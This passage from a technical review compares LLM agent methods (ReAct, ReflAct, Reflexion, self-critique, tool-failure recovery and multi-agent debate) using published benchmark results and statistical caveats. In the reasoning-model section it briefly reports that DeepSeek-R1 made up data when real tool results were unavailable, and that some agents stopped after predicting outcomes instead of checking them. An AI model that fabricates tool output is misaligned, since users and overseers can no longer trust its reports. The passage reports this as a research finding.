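| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |

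GPT-4o's 85.1% with ReAct, against zero under the stricter parser, shows how hard it is to compare ReAct scores across studies.

With both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, ReAct failed some tasks that the agent without thoughts solved, which the average doesn't show. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs, but the transcripts show a plausible cause. In one, the agent needed a bar of soap. It had already taken a soap bottle from a cabinet and put it back. Its next thought sent it to the same cabinet to look for the bar, and it got stuck in a loop.

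Kim and colleagues also measured how a thought affects the choice of action. They used entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many actions and low when it strongly favours one. For Llama 3.1 8B, average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. A thought makes the model favour one action more strongly, which helps when the thought is right and does damage when it is wrong.

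Their alternative, ReflAct, prompts the model to reflect on its current state in relation to the goal before each action, whereas ReAct prompts it to plan what to do next. In the example above, the agent would note where it is, what it is holding and what it still needs. Simply stating the situation or the goal did worse than ReAct, so comparing the situation with the goal seems to matter. However, ReflAct's worked example on ALFWorld had a reflection before every action, while ReAct's had only a few thoughts, so some of the gain may come from reflecting more often.

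Kim and colleagues also tried an agent that planned once, at the first step, and then only acted. With GPT-4o, it matched ReAct on ALFWorld (85.8% against 85.1%). With Llama 3.1 8B, it completed only 14.7% of tasks on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, against ReAct's 27.5%. A capable model in a stable environment can apparently plan at the start and then act, while a weaker model benefits from reminders along the way.

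### Reasoning models inside agent loops

A reasoning model thinks before it acts even if the prompt has no place for thoughts. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie et al., 2025) uses a framework called LaRMA to compare three ordinary models with five reasoning models on nine kinds of task. The table gives some of their success rates under ReAct.

| Task | Three ordinary models | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) |
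|---|---|---|---|
| Generating a plan | 20–60% | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| Calling a tool with the right parameters | 83–89% | 16.2% | 86.5% |
| ALFWorld | 84–95% | 83.6% | 89.1% |
| WebShop | 71–82% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| HotpotQA | 27–31% | 43.6% | 30.9% |

The two reasoning models were far better at planning, which mostly requires reasoning about constraints and consequences. They had no clear advantage in household or shopping tasks, where an agent has to act to get the information it needs. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly at tool calls because it tended to make up data when real-time results were unavailable. Training for reasoning didn't guarantee good planning, since GLM-Zero, another reasoning model, generated no correct plans.

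The ALFWorld, WebShop and HotpotQA scores are each based on 55 tasks, so one task changes a score by 1.8 points. The WebShop scores are well above the 59.6% that the original ReAct paper reports for human experts, which suggests easier tasks or more lenient scoring.

The reasoning models were slower. Under ReAct, DeepSeek-R1 took about 13 times as long per task as GPT-4o, although it used only 1.4 times as many tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 2.5 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about 4% more tokens. The speed of the providers' servers may explain part of the difference. Models also take longer to write new text than to read the history, so total tokens are a poor guide to waiting time in an agent loop.

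The LaRMA study also removed ReAct's written thoughts. Without them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, improved on all three interactive benchmarks, by 5.5 points on ALFWorld and 12.7 on each of the other two. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, solved two to four fewer tasks on each. Among the non-reasoning models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on ALFWorld without thoughts and better on WebShop. A required thought step may be redundant for a model that already reasons, but the two reasoning models' opposite results don't establish this.

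Removing the worked examples had a much larger effect on ALFWorld. GPT-4o's score dropped from 89.1% to 5.5%, while DeepSeek-R1's dropped from 83.6% to 63.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 89.1% to 70.9%. This fits Verma and colleagues' finding that agents depend heavily on their examples, and suggests that reasoning models depend on them less. On HotpotQA, the examples made little difference to any model.

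Reflexion raised most scores, as expected from a method that allows several retries with feedback. In plan generation, DeepSeek-R1 went from 93.6% to 100% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 60% to 80%. The better reasoning models typically came close to their best score after one or two retries, while ordinary models often needed four or five.

An ordinary model can also do the acting and a reasoning model can write the lessons. GPT-4o's success rate at predicting the results of a plan was 41.8% when it wrote its own lessons and 68.6% when DeepSeek-R1 wrote them. Plan generation didn't improve (34.6% against 36.4%), so having a better model write the lessons doesn't always make up for a weak acting model.

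### Agents that think when they should look

An agent can also reason at length about a question that one command would answer. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define overthinking in agents as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They looked for three signs of it:

- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps planning and hardly acts.
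- **Rogue actions:** after an error, the agent issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for the result of the first.
- **Premature disengagement:** the agent stops because it has predicted the outcome and hasn't checked it.

The team ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each of the 3,908 transcripts, without knowing whether the fix had worked, and gave it an overthinking score from 0 to 10. A score of 0–3 meant the agent interacted properly with its environment, and 8–10 meant it ignored feedback completely. Four experts also scored 20 of the transcripts, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

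Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Across models, each one-point increase in the score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower for reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower for the others. These correlations don't show that overthinking caused the failures. Smaller models scored higher on overthinking, and they would solve fewer issues anyway. This definition of overthinking also includes giving up early, which nearly always leads to failure.

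A comparison within one model avoids the first of these problems. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0% of issues for $400 at low effort and 29.1% for $1,400 at high effort. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% for $800. The score therefore helps to pick out good attempts, and using it this way costs less than high effort. However, a high score could be a sign that an attempt is failing rather than the cause, so the result doesn't prove that a bad attempt would have succeeded with less thinking.

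Overthinking in this sense is different from reasoning for a long time. o1 had a slightly higher average overthinking score at low effort (2.8) than at high effort (2.4), so lowering the effort setting is a doubtful remedy. The LaRMA study used another measure and found that DeepSeek-R1 overthought more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Claude's reasoning was longer on seven of the nine tasks. It also describes reasoning models that wrote out several future actions with predicted results, and so never received the real ones.

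When o1 at high effort used its native tool-call format instead of writing actions as text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains this, because the same change raised o1's score only from 36% to 41% on a separate test of multi-step tool use. Even so, a developer whose agent reasons too much and acts too little should try the model's native tool-call format before rewriting the prompt.

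### Do newer models still overthink?

The evidence on newer models is indirect. The models in the overthinking study date from early 2025 or before. Developers have since trained models to reason between tool calls, so that they can reconsider after an unexpected result. MacStories, a technology site, credits Anthropic with introducing this feature in Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, followed with its M2 model.

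MiniMax (2025) compared keeping the reasoning from earlier steps with deleting it. Keeping it raised the score from 64 to 87 on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tests, and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches. On SWE-bench Verified the gain was only 2.2 points. Thoughts written between actions matter for this model, in contrast to the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results above. But the test doesn't show how a model trained only to act would compare, because a model that learned to work with its earlier reasoning in view will probably do worse without it. The results do give developers a reason to check that the harness passes earlier reasoning back to the model.

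Models still produce redundant reasoning. *DyCon* (2026) used an LLM judge to find the step where the correct answer first appeared in a model's reasoning. In several reasoning models, this was typically well before the end. Some of the later steps may be useful checks, since a model's first answer isn't always right. The analysis covers only reasoning, so it can't show whether agents built on these models neglect their tools.

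Agents can also act too much. *Thinking by Doing* (2025) describes models that tried one action after another without analysing the best route, and so learned little from each result. Telling an agent to act sooner could help if it only plans, but would make this behaviour worse. Developers should therefore read some transcripts to see which fault their agent has before changing its prompt.

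## Does self-critique work without an outside check?

Self-critique without an outside check works mainly on problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. On other problems, a model that reviews its own work often changes enough right answers to wrong ones to cancel most or all of its corrections. Reflexion, which gets feedback on whether each attempt succeeded, has performed better, but it is less clear how much of its gain comes from the written lessons and how much from the extra attempts.

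### Reflexion's results

A Reflexion agent retries a failed task with its own written lessons in the prompt. On ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues reset the environment before each retry, so every trial began from the same state. In one run, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, looked for a lamp in the wrong place and failed. It then wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should find the lamp first. The second trial succeeded within a few steps. The lesson helped partly because the room was the same the second time. An agent can't restore the starting state this way after it has sent an email.

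These are some of the 2023 results:

| Benchmark | Model | Source of the verdict | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-3 | Environment, plus a rule that detects stuck runs | about 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (with ReAct) | GPT-4 | Comparison with the true answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval | GPT-4 | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| Leetcode Hard (40 problems) | GPT-4 | Tests written by the model | 7.5% | 15.0% |
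| MBPP (short Python problems) | GPT-4 | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 77.1% |

In ALFWorld, a rule ended a trial if the agent kept getting the same response to the same action, or took more than 30 actions. On WebShop, a simulated shop, Reflexion showed no sign of improvement after four trials, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

On MBPP, Reflexion did worse than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to the model's own tests, which passed some wrong code. Of the programs that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong program passes, the loop ends early and the agent submits it.

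That explains why Reflexion gained little on MBPP, but not why it lost accuracy, since a single attempt would have submitted the same faulty program. A better explanation for the loss is that the model's tests also rejected correct programs, each time prompting the model to rewrite working code. Of the MBPP programs that failed these tests, 59% were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. The three-point drop could also be ordinary variation between runs.

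Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion with parts removed, using 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with full Reflexion. When it reflected without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept editing programs that already worked. When it had test results but wrote no lessons, it solved 60%. The 52% and 68% results each differ from the single-attempt result by only four problems, so they are weak evidence that both the tests and the lessons matter.

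### The break-and-repair formula

Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly. When it revises its answers, it breaks a correct one with probability $b$ and repairs a wrong one with probability $r$. Its accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)r.$$

Revision helps only if $(1-a)r > ab$, which is the same as $a < r/(r+b)$.

If self-critique breaks $b$ = 10% of right answers and repairs $r$ = 30% of wrong ones, a model that starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000 loses 60 and gains 120, so it ends with 660. A model that starts with 900 loses 90 and gains only 30, so it ends with 840. The break-even point is 75% accuracy. Above that, self-critique lowers accuracy even though the model is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to break a right one, because it has more than three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

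Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applies the same formula to 29 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained 25.5 points, because it started at 17.4% accuracy. The 70B model changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones but lost 1.1 points, because it started at 89%.

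An evaluator with the true answers sets $b$ to zero, so accuracy becomes $a + (1-a)r$ and can't fall. Good unit tests come close to this. If they almost never reject correct code, $b$ stays near zero even when they miss many bugs. In a retry loop, false alarms are therefore more dangerous than missed bugs, which only leave wrong code unrepaired.

### Revising with and without the right answer

Huang and colleagues measured how much self-critique benefits from access to the true answers. In their 2023 tests, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, a program stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

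| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopped when right | No outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Even the gains with the true answers may involve little self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a wrong answer leaves four. Guessing two of those four would find the right one half the time, which would have raised GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%. It scored 89.7%, so guessing by elimination could account for nearly all of the gain.

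When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers to GSM8K questions without access to the correct ones, it kept about three-quarters of them. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably judge their own reasoning. They add that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems can push it towards one of them.

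The evidence that self-critique without an outside check does harm is strong for the weaker models, including Llama-2, which fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. It is much weaker for GPT-4-Turbo, which fell from 91.5% to between 90.0% and 91.0% after two rounds across three review prompts, a loss of one to three questions out of 200.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the conclusion, arguing that self-correction works if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero, meaning that the model always picks its most likely token. Those conditions can't be sufficient, because accuracy still fell when Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature with a prompt that described the answer as possibly correct or incorrect.

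A poor first prompt can also make self-critique look better than it is. *Self-Refine* reported that several rounds of critique raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task where the model wrote text using a list of given concepts. Huang and colleagues found that the review prompt explained the task better than the first prompt. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-critique lowered this to 75.1%.

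The large gain for Llama-3.1-8B in Zhang's study probably has a similar cause. The model's first answers were right only 17.4% of the time, and revision raised this to 43.0%. Pushkin and colleagues measured 67.3% for the same model on the same benchmark when they gave it only the problem, so a better first prompt would have helped far more than revision did.

### Do newer models correct themselves?

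Reasoning models often check their work within a single response. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in the reasoning of eight such models with what came later. Most of the later reflections just confirmed the first answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Models can repair some errors mid-response. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found that even models not trained as reasoning models could recover. Models may find their own mistakes harder to spot than inserted ones. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B correctly judged another model's flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time, but its own only 17.3% of the time.

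A separate revision pass adds little for some strong models. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, a second pass lowered GPT-5.2's average accuracy from 84.2% to 83.1% over five runs, and GPT-5-mini's from 96.8% to 96.4%. Zhang's results are more varied, with revision lowering accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference.

Zhang's panel also includes reasoning models, some of which gained. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K, with 130 repairs and 44 breaks. Phi-4-reasoning-plus made 27 repairs and 31 breaks on the same problems. However, a token limit cut off about half of Phi's first reasoning attempts, so some of its repairs may just be the model finishing its work.

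*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence in favour of self-critique. Its tasks include SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false to make a logical formula true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. The paper also uses BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The break and repair rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

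| Model and task | First answer | Revised | Break rate $b$ | Repair rate $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 0.5% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH multiple choice | 39.0% | 42.8% | 8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 3% | 25% |
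| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2% | 35.4% | 27% | 16% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on SAT but more than a third of them on BBEH, so the risk of breaking right answers depends heavily on the task. Within BBEH, self-critique helped more on tasks that LLM judges rated as easier to verify (correlation 0.65). A model that can reliably check its own answers therefore doesn't strictly need an outside check. But a short program can check a SAT solution exactly with very little compute, so developers have little reason to rely on self-critique for tasks like this.

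The study compares one answer with a revised answer that took one or two more calls. It doesn't test whether using those calls to generate new answers and vote among them would have done as well, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The two Gemini gains in the table are also too small to rule out chance.

The wording of a self-critique prompt affects how often a model changes its answer. Zhang tested five revision prompts on 11 models using BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral prompt least, and prompts that urged models to switch answers added more new errors than corrections. Stav and colleagues found an extreme case in the word game Codenames, where Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse. Developers can log how often self-critique changes the answer, since a very high rate suggests that the model is replacing its work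 indiscriminately.

An agent could also revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained a filter to choose them from signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the filter chose raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy by 27.6 points, while using the filter left it unchanged. Zhang warns that missing records make it impossible to confirm that every filter was tested on data it hadn't been tuned on, so these figures may be too favourable.

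### Is a plain retry enough?

An agent with an outside check can retry without writing a lesson. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared simple retries with complex coding agents on HumanEval and measured the cost of each. Their "retry" agent called GPT-4 up to five times, until its code passed the example tests supplied with the problem. Their "warming" agent did the same but raised the temperature as it retried, to make later attempts more varied. The results below are averages over five runs with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

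| Agent | Accuracy | Cost for 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (step-by-step debugging) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (search over many candidate solutions) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

No complex agent beat warming by a meaningful margin, and all of them cost more. Reflexion did no better than a single attempt, and with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 it did clearly worse (80.2% against 86.5%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written lesson, because the retry agents used the supplied tests while Reflexion's settings had it generate its own. The quality of the tests may therefore explain part of the gap. HumanEval was also nearly solved by then, and Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether reflection helps on harder programming tasks.

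Other experiments suggest that the lesson can help. In the original ALFWorld test, an agent that retried without lessons stopped improving after six or seven trials, while the Reflexion agent kept solving new tasks through the twelfth. On HotpotQA, writing a lesson added 8 points over just showing the model its last attempt.

*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) tests retries on exam questions that a model had answered incorrectly, with and without a written explanation of the mistake. A plain retry raised GPT-4's accuracy from 78.6% to 82.7%, and a retry with the explanation raised it to 87.6%. The explanation helped Claude 3 Opus by a similar amount but did not help Gemini 1.5 Pro. These gains may be overstated because the reflections could reveal the right answers, as suggested by the 97.1% accuracy of an "Unredacted" version. The redacted versions may still have contained hints.

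A lesson from an earlier attempt is probably most useful when it contains something the model wouldn't know on a fresh attempt, such as where a lamp is. On a short programming problem, another sample may be just as good. Developers should test a plain retry first, because it is simpler and gives them a baseline for judging more elaborate methods.

### Recovering from tool failures

In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults (80.9%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3%). The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both well behind current models, and attempted 20 tasks, such as booking flights and handling support tickets, twice in every setting. The benchmark injected faults into some tool calls, which returned time-outs, rate-limit errors, or incomplete or outdated data. Gupta concludes that simpler agents recover better and that reflection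 may make faults more damaging.

The sample is too small to support that. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.809 \times 0.191}{47} + \frac{0.673 \times 0.327}{52}} \approx 0.087.$$

The difference of 0.135 is about 1.6 standard errors. If the two strategies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The real uncertainty is greater, because many of the faults came from repeated runs of the same few tasks. On reworded instructions, ReAct's lead of 90.0% to 86.3% is a difference of three runs out of 80.

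The result is still plausible, because the best response to a time-out is often to repeat the same call, and a written lesson adds nothing to that. Reflexion averaged 1.8 extra tool calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for ReAct.

Outside feedback also helps only if the model acts on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents with a tool that checks whether their cited web links work. With GPT-5.1, 0.6% of the links in the final responses were dead. With GPT-5-nano, 7.5% were dead, because the model called the tool and then proposed the same dead links again, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

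### Training models to recover

Developers can train a model to use feedback better. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) started with correct tool-use conversations and introduced an error into one call in each, by calling tools in the wrong order, repeating a call needlessly, picking the wrong tool or corrupting the arguments. An LLM then wrote the error message. Each training example paired the failure with a short diagnosis and the correct call, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for matching both.

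The table gives the share of failed calls that Llama-3.1-8B repaired on about 1,000 test cases.

| Version | Repaired in one try | Repaired in at least one of five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Prompted to reflect | 1.5% | 12.6% |
| Trained to imitate the examples | 3.2% | 16.9% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 26.4% |

Training helped much more than prompting, but the trained model still repaired fewer than 5% of calls on the first try. The five-try score is useful only if something can recognise the successful repair. The test errors were the same four types as the training errors. Gains were modest on BFCL v3, a separate function-calling benchmark, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 11.0% to 14.9% on multi-turn tasks. Su and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

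Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used more realistic failures in *Agent-Reflex*. They logged 177,700 tool responses, found 24,510 errors among them, and injected similar errors into simulated tool environments. They then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and derived written recovery rules for each environment. They gave Qwen3-8B these rules while it generated example recoveries, then trained it on the successful ones with the rules removed, so that it learned to recover without them. Afterward, they trained it with reinforcement learning in which some tools were faulty.

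This table compares versions of Qwen3-8B. EnvScaler is a method that trains the model in simulated tool environments without teaching reflection specifically.

| Version | Average on five tool-use benchmarks | τ²-bench, normal tools | τ²-bench, faulty tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.2 | 26.2 | 14.1 |
| Reflexion prompting | 44.7 | 34.5 | 17.2 |
| EnvScaler | 50.9 | 37.9 | 20.8 |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 62.1 | 38.4 |

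With faulty tools, the Agent-Reflex model scored more than twice as high as the same model with Reflexion prompting. Much of that lead comes from better tool use in general, since Agent-Reflex was also far ahead when the tools worked. But it also seems to recover better, because it kept 62% of its normal score when tools failed, compared with 50% for Reflexion prompting and 55% for EnvScaler. Removing the examples in which the model recovers from its own error lowered its average score under tool faults and confusing user behaviour from 45.9 to 41.3.

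Nobody has shown that this training would help the strongest models as much. In the same kind of test, GPT-5.2 scored 61 with faulty tools, well above the trained 8B model, but 81 with working ones, so even a much stronger model could get better at recovering from tool faults.

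## Does debate beat asking the same model several times?

Debate usually doesn't beat asking the same model several times when both use the same amount of compute. Debate tends to be more accurate than a single answer, but so does a vote among independent answers, which takes less compute. The strongest results for debate come from teams of different models that are asked to give evidence, and even those gains are mostly small.

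### How a debate runs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard form of peer debate. In each round after the first, the program pastes the other copies' full responses into the prompt of each copy of the model and asks for an updated answer.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of GPT-3.5 got a total of 225 gems by trial and error, and another got the correct answer, 595. After reading the other solution, the first copy fixed its ruby count but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. It accepted 595 only after another exchange.

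Debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 over two rounds scored 81.8% on arithmetic, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single answer. On GSM8K, debate scored 85.0%, the vote 81.0% and a single answer 77.0%. The vote apparently pooled only three answers, so debate used more model calls.

Unlike a vote, debate can reach an answer that no model started with. In a problem about an interrupted download, ChatGPT and Google's Bard both began with wrong answers, and ChatGPT found the right one after reading Bard's attempt. But groups also settled on wrong answers and confidently affirmed them. Du and colleagues found the models rather agreeable, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

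In judged debate, two debaters defend opposite answers before a judge, which can be a model or a person. Du and colleagues note that an earlier proposal of this kind used human judges, with the aim of checking the work of powerful AI systems. Judged debate can therefore succeed by helping a weaker judge, even if the debaters' own answers don't improve.

### Several voices in one response

In internal debate, one model writes all the sides, and reasoning models do something like this without being asked. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to their ordinary counterparts, built on the same base models. An LLM judge looked for conversational behaviour in the reasoning. On the same problem and at a similar length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its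 ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. DeepSeek-R1 showed more conversational behaviour on harder problems.

This comparison can't show that the voices make the models more accurate, because training for reasoning changes much else. Two further experiments by the same team provide more direct evidence. Strengthening an internal feature linked to surprise in conversation improved the accuracy of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Two 3-billion-parameter models also improved faster during reinforcement learning when first trained on reasoning written as dialogue rather than monologue. The advantage was largest early in training.

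Neither experiment tests whether telling a finished model to stage a debate helps. A prompt in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) comes closer. It asked a model to identify ambiguities, propose and evaluate interpretations, and choose one before answering. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require four linked facts, and with a limit of 2,000 thinking tokens, the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 41.2% to 44.9% but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 27.1% to 23.9%. Tran and Kiela think the prompt helps Gemini because it otherwise leaves many of its thinking tokens unused. An instruction to consider several views may therefore work mainly by making a model think for longer.

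### Nine answers and a vote

If three copies of a model each answer in three rounds, the debate produces nine responses. If the debate beats a single response, the cause may be the discussion or just the eight extra attempts. The fair comparison is therefore self-consistency with nine samples.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran this comparison on 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. They chose small models partly because the strongest models already score so high on these benchmarks that debate can hardly improve their results. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 100 problems per benchmark.

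| Benchmark | One answer | Debate (3 copies, 3 rounds) | Vote among 9 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on every benchmark except arithmetic, where scores were already close to the maximum. Compared with a vote among nine answers, debate tied on three benchmarks and lost on CommonSenseQA, while using 3.4 times as many tokens and taking 1.6 times as long. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but the debaters had to reread one another's answers in every round. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then barely changed through the fifth round.

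The study also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Long transcripts filled the context window (the most text a model can handle in one call) and left no room for an answer, so the model returned empty responses, which the scoring program marked wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate scored 1.8 points below voting, but the two were level after the researchers enlarged the window. Developers testing debate with reasoning models should count the empty responses before trusting the score.

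How a program extracts answers can also reverse the result. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, scored Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K in two ways. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When every response had to end with its answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from answers that were easier for the program to read.

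### One long chain of thought

A developer could also use the whole budget on one longer chain of thought. Tran and Kiela tested each method with the same limit on thinking tokens, on four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts. In their version of debate, two debaters answer, criticise each other, and pass everything to an aggregator. In their "ensemble", several workers answer independently and a judge picks the best answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

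| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Debate | Ensemble with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the highest average at each of these limits, though its lead over debate was under a point at the largest two. Debate did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, a limit too low for useful reasoning. Debate also beat the ensemble at most limits, which seems to conflict with the results on voting. However, a judge chose the ensemble's answer instead of counting votes, so a poor judge could reject a correct majority answer.

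Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception. On MuSiQue with a 5,000-token limit, it scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% as a single agent. But the single agent tended to stop well short of the limit. When prompted to think longer, it scored 45.5%, so most of debate's lead probably came from extra thinking.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument based on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in its context, and $M$ the messages that agents pass to one another. If the messages derive from $C$, then

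$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the full text it summarises, so an ideal reader of the full text does at least as well.

Real models use their context imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela accept that a multi-agent system can win when a single agent uses its context badly. When they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a pipeline of agents working in sequence beat the single agent. They didn't run this test on debate. The argument has a more basic weakness for reasoning problems, because the inequality doesn't address computation. A mathematics question already contains all the information needed to answer it, and the difficulty lies in computing the answer.

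### Why discussion may not help on average

Choi and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how agents revise their answers. In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five identical agents each have a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers will be right and two wrong. Adding these gives weights of 6 and 4, which is still 60%. A lucky round with four right answers raises the figure to 70%, and an unlucky one with two lowers it to 50%, but the expected value stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In symbols, if $p_t$ is an agent's probability of giving the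 right answer after round $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{the past}] = p_{t-1}.$$

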